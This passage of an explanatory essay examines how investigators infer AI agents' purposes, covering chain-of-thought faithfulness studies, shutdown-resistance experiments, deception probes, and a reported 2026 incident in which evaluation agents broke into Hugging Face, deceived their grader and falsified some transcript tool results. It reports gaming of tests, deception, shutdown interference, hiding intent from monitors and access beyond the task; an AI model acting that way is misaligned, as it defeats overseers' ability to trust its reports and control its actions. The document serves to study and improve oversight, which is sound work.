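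But a model's written reasoning may omit what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note giving a professor's answer. They selected cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Since the hint had evidently influenced these answers, a faithful explanation should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

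The models could easily use those hints without writing anything down. In August 2025, METR repeated the exercise with hints that took several steps to work out, and the models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used the hints. The two results are consistent because a model needs to write out its reasoning to carry out a complicated plan, so the plan tends to appear in the text, but a simple influence on its choice may not.

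Training can destroy this advantage. In another 2025 experiment, OpenAI penalized a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning. OpenAI now tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, according to METR, which may be one reason the agents in the July attack were so open.

OpenAI's technical report describes the models as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the automated grader. METR searched for agents that deceptively manipulated their reasoning text and found no evidence of any, even though at least a fifth of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with other parts of their transcripts. One agent seemed to assume that its thoughts might not be logged. If the models' openness depends on that assumption, it could fade once they learn that overseers read their reasoning.

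OpenAI also reports that its current monitors, which read the chain of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the agents' reasoning contained the plan. It is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would detect the next incident, because OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to improve their recall of this kind of behaviour.

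For long and complicated tasks, current models' reasoning is usually a good guide to what they are planning, though text that reveals a bad plan is more informative than text that reveals none. The reasoning is a less reliable guide to why they prefer one plan to another. In one of Anthropic's break-ins, for example, the model repeatedly said it was in a simulation, but this doesn't show whether that belief affected what it did.

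### Removing the incentive

The behavioural definition suggests an experiment: change what an action would achieve and see whether the agent still takes it. Suppose the firm has three explanations for the leak. The agent may have wanted the press to have the file, it may simply have followed the planted sentence, or it may have taken an unlabelled address in the contact list for a colleague's. The firm can replay the run many times with one change at a time. The table gives the leak rate that each explanation predicts:

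| Change | Wanted the press to have the file | Followed the planted sentence | Mistook the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note states that the press already has the file | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| The planted sentence is gone | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| The address carries the label "press" | Little change | Little change | Falls |

The results may be less clear-cut, since an agent could be responding to more than one of these. If the leaks stop when the firm removes an incentive, the incentive probably mattered. If they continue, the cause is less clear, because the agent may have another goal or a habit from training that persists without any reward. For example, a model whose developer often rewarded it for searching a system for answers might still do so on a test that nobody scores.

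A dispute in 2025 shows how much such a test can change the interpretation. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 model disabled the shutdown and carried on in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

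Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a different explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The prompt told the model to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without making clear which took priority. When they specified that the shutdown did, resistance fell to zero in the models they tested, including o3.

This is strong evidence against an overriding drive to survive, because a clearer instruction should not have removed such a drive. It doesn't exclude a weaker one, since a model might prefer to keep running and still obey a clear order to stop. Palisade then tested more models with more explicit prompts. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that some still interfered despite instructions not to, in up to 97% of runs under some conditions. The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Models were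 less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, even though developers usually put their most important rules there.

Ambiguity explains only some of the resistance. The remaining cases don't establish self-preservation, since the models may have been trying to finish the maths. Under the definition of intent in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a model that disables a shutdown to finish its task intends to avoid the shutdown as a means to that end. It may not also value survival for its own sake. Researchers could test this by telling the model that another copy will complete the remaining problems. If it then lets the computer shut down, it was probably protecting the task.

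Two careful readers could disagree about the system's intent even if every transcript in this dispute were complete and accurate. Changing the system's instructions led to progress on the question.

### Internal activity

The numbers a model computes while producing each word offer evidence that doesn't depend on what it writes. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize patterns in these numbers. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research set a probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. At that threshold, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in their tests.

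A probe can pick up something that merely accompanies deception, such as the topic of secrecy. A more demanding test is to alter the pattern the probe detects and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers still need cases where they know the right answer. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This is encouraging for investigators with full access, but a planted goal may be easier to find than one that emerged by accident.

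Ordinary logs don't include the values a model computes internally, but anyone who has the weights and the exact text the model read and wrote can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences, by running the text through the model again. To allow this later, an operator has to save the model as well as the transcript. OpenAI encrypted the main model from the July attack but kept its weights, so a later study may still be possible.

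### The METR and Redwood investigation

The most complete published evidence about the agents' purposes comes from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and their understanding changed considerably as the company gave them more data.

| Visit (2026) | Transcripts available | What the visit added |
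|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | A first reading, with little time for the complete message-board data |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | Evidence that these transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete set, and the discovery that agents had falsified some tool results |

The first 285 transcripts were a poor basis for general claims about motive. OpenAI found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so agents that read the message board and went no further were less likely to be included. The last set of transcripts came from a simpler search for agents that had interacted with the board.

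The researchers tested completeness by working backwards from the board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. In the final set, they found the exact action behind 93 and the likely writer of six more. Financial auditors usually test completeness this way. The board was a useful second record, but it was not fully protected, because agents had gained administrator access to the system by 19 July and OpenAI copied the data the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered it much.

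Most of the transcripts were too long for a person to read, often running to millions of tokens. The researchers therefore delegated most of the reading to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice to review the attack, because agents based on the same model had taken part in it. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. It did notice that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. The first reader's account of the mislabelled code change failed to make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second reader suggested that even this account might be too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

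If a reader misreports what happened in a transcript, a researcher can often correct the mistake by finding the relevant command. Mistakes about motive are harder to correct because the finding is itself the reader's interpretation. A researcher could test the reader by mixing in transcripts from agents with known goals and counting how often the reader names the right goal.

Outsiders have even less evidence. The private version of the report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased many others.

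### Did the agents want the solutions or the scorer?

The three organizations that examined the attack agree that the agents were trying to cheat on their test. They differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face.

| Investigator | Main records | Inferred purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Commands recovered from an outside computer, matched with its own logs | To steal the test solutions |
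| OpenAI | Transcripts with reasoning, and earlier training runs | To find solutions, with beliefs about the grader keeping the agents going |
| METR | Transcripts with reasoning, and the message board | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked, in order to trick it |

The first account comes from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In the summary that Schneier quotes, the company presents its conclusion as an inference. It was reasonable to suspect that the agents wanted test answers, because the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or to a similar test called CyberGym.

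The agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and their reasoning suggested they believed that the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent passes, would also check how they had obtained the flag. Many seemed convinced that their task was impossible to solve in the intended way. They therefore needed to make a cheat look legitimate, and hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records of other agents' attempts.

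METR had its AI readers examine 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. The readers found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. When they had to name one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. METR did not have time to inspect these classifications closely, and it considers the distinction between the two motives often ambiguous. An agent that looked for another agent's attempt may have done so to learn about scoring.

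METR's interpretation is still better supported. It explains why agents that already had their flags kept going, which a simple search for answers does not. It also fits the behaviour of a leading coordinator, which hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to break into and seemed to lose interest once others found no connection. The definition by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues predicts roughly this behaviour when an intended outcome can no longer be achieved. However, the coordinator's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

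Hugging Face's own logs could hardly have shown whether an agent wanted a solution or a clue about the scorer. It would download the same dataset for either purpose, so the download has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Swarm traces reports that agents also searched Hugging Face's internal Slack for information about their evaluation. That fits an interest in the scorer slightly better, but an agent looking for solutions might also search Slack, since a chat could mention where they are.

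OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. It did not examine how an agent had found it, as the agents feared it would, so most of them could have passed days earlier. The agents attacked because of what they had read and come to believe, which was recorded only in the transcripts. An investigator who studied only the scoring program would have found no reason for the attack.

OpenAI could also run an experiment in which it tells some agents that the scorer checks only the flag, leaves others with the published description, and compares how often each group goes outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available for this test, but METR estimates that it made up only about 5% of the agents involved, so the result might not apply to the main model.

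### The falsified transcripts

If agents falsified their transcripts, a reader might doubt any account of their purposes that relies on those transcripts. METR found small, obvious falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts, which is in some tension with OpenAI's statement that the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors see.

The statements are compatible if OpenAI means that no agent changed a stored log. METR also found no case in which an agent successfully edited an earlier entry in the real transcript. Agents altered some log files they could access, but the transcripts METR read did not come from those files.

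OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. If it means that the logs contained no false results, the two accounts conflict, unless OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the ones METR received. The ambiguity made little practical difference during the attack, because the grader did not read transcripts and OpenAI had not switched on its chain-of-thought monitors for these runs. But it matters for future monitoring, and OpenAI could resolve it by stating whether its monitors would have received the same tool results as METR.

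The false results have a limited effect on METR's account of motive, because they changed what some commands appeared to do, while the evidence about purpose comes mostly from the agents' reasoning and messages. The reasoning next to the false results also shows that the aim of the falsification was to find out whether the automated scorer could be fooled. METR can't rule out subtler falsification that it missed, though it would have expected to see some intermediate attempts.

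### What records contribute

Records can establish most of the facts that an explanation of the agent's purpose must fit. For the leaked email, the gateway's log shows what the agent sent, and a complete transcript shows what it had read and been told. Together they could rule out the claim that the agent was obeying the employee, if nothing she wrote asked for the email. They could also rule out the claim that the agent knew the address belonged to a journalist, if nothing it had read revealed this.

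Choosing among the remaining purposes takes inference and, where possible, experiment. The firm should preserve everything needed for a replay so that someone can later change the agent's incentives and see what it does. If the vendor retires the model first, the firm may be unable to determine the agent's purpose even if it can prove every step that led to the email.
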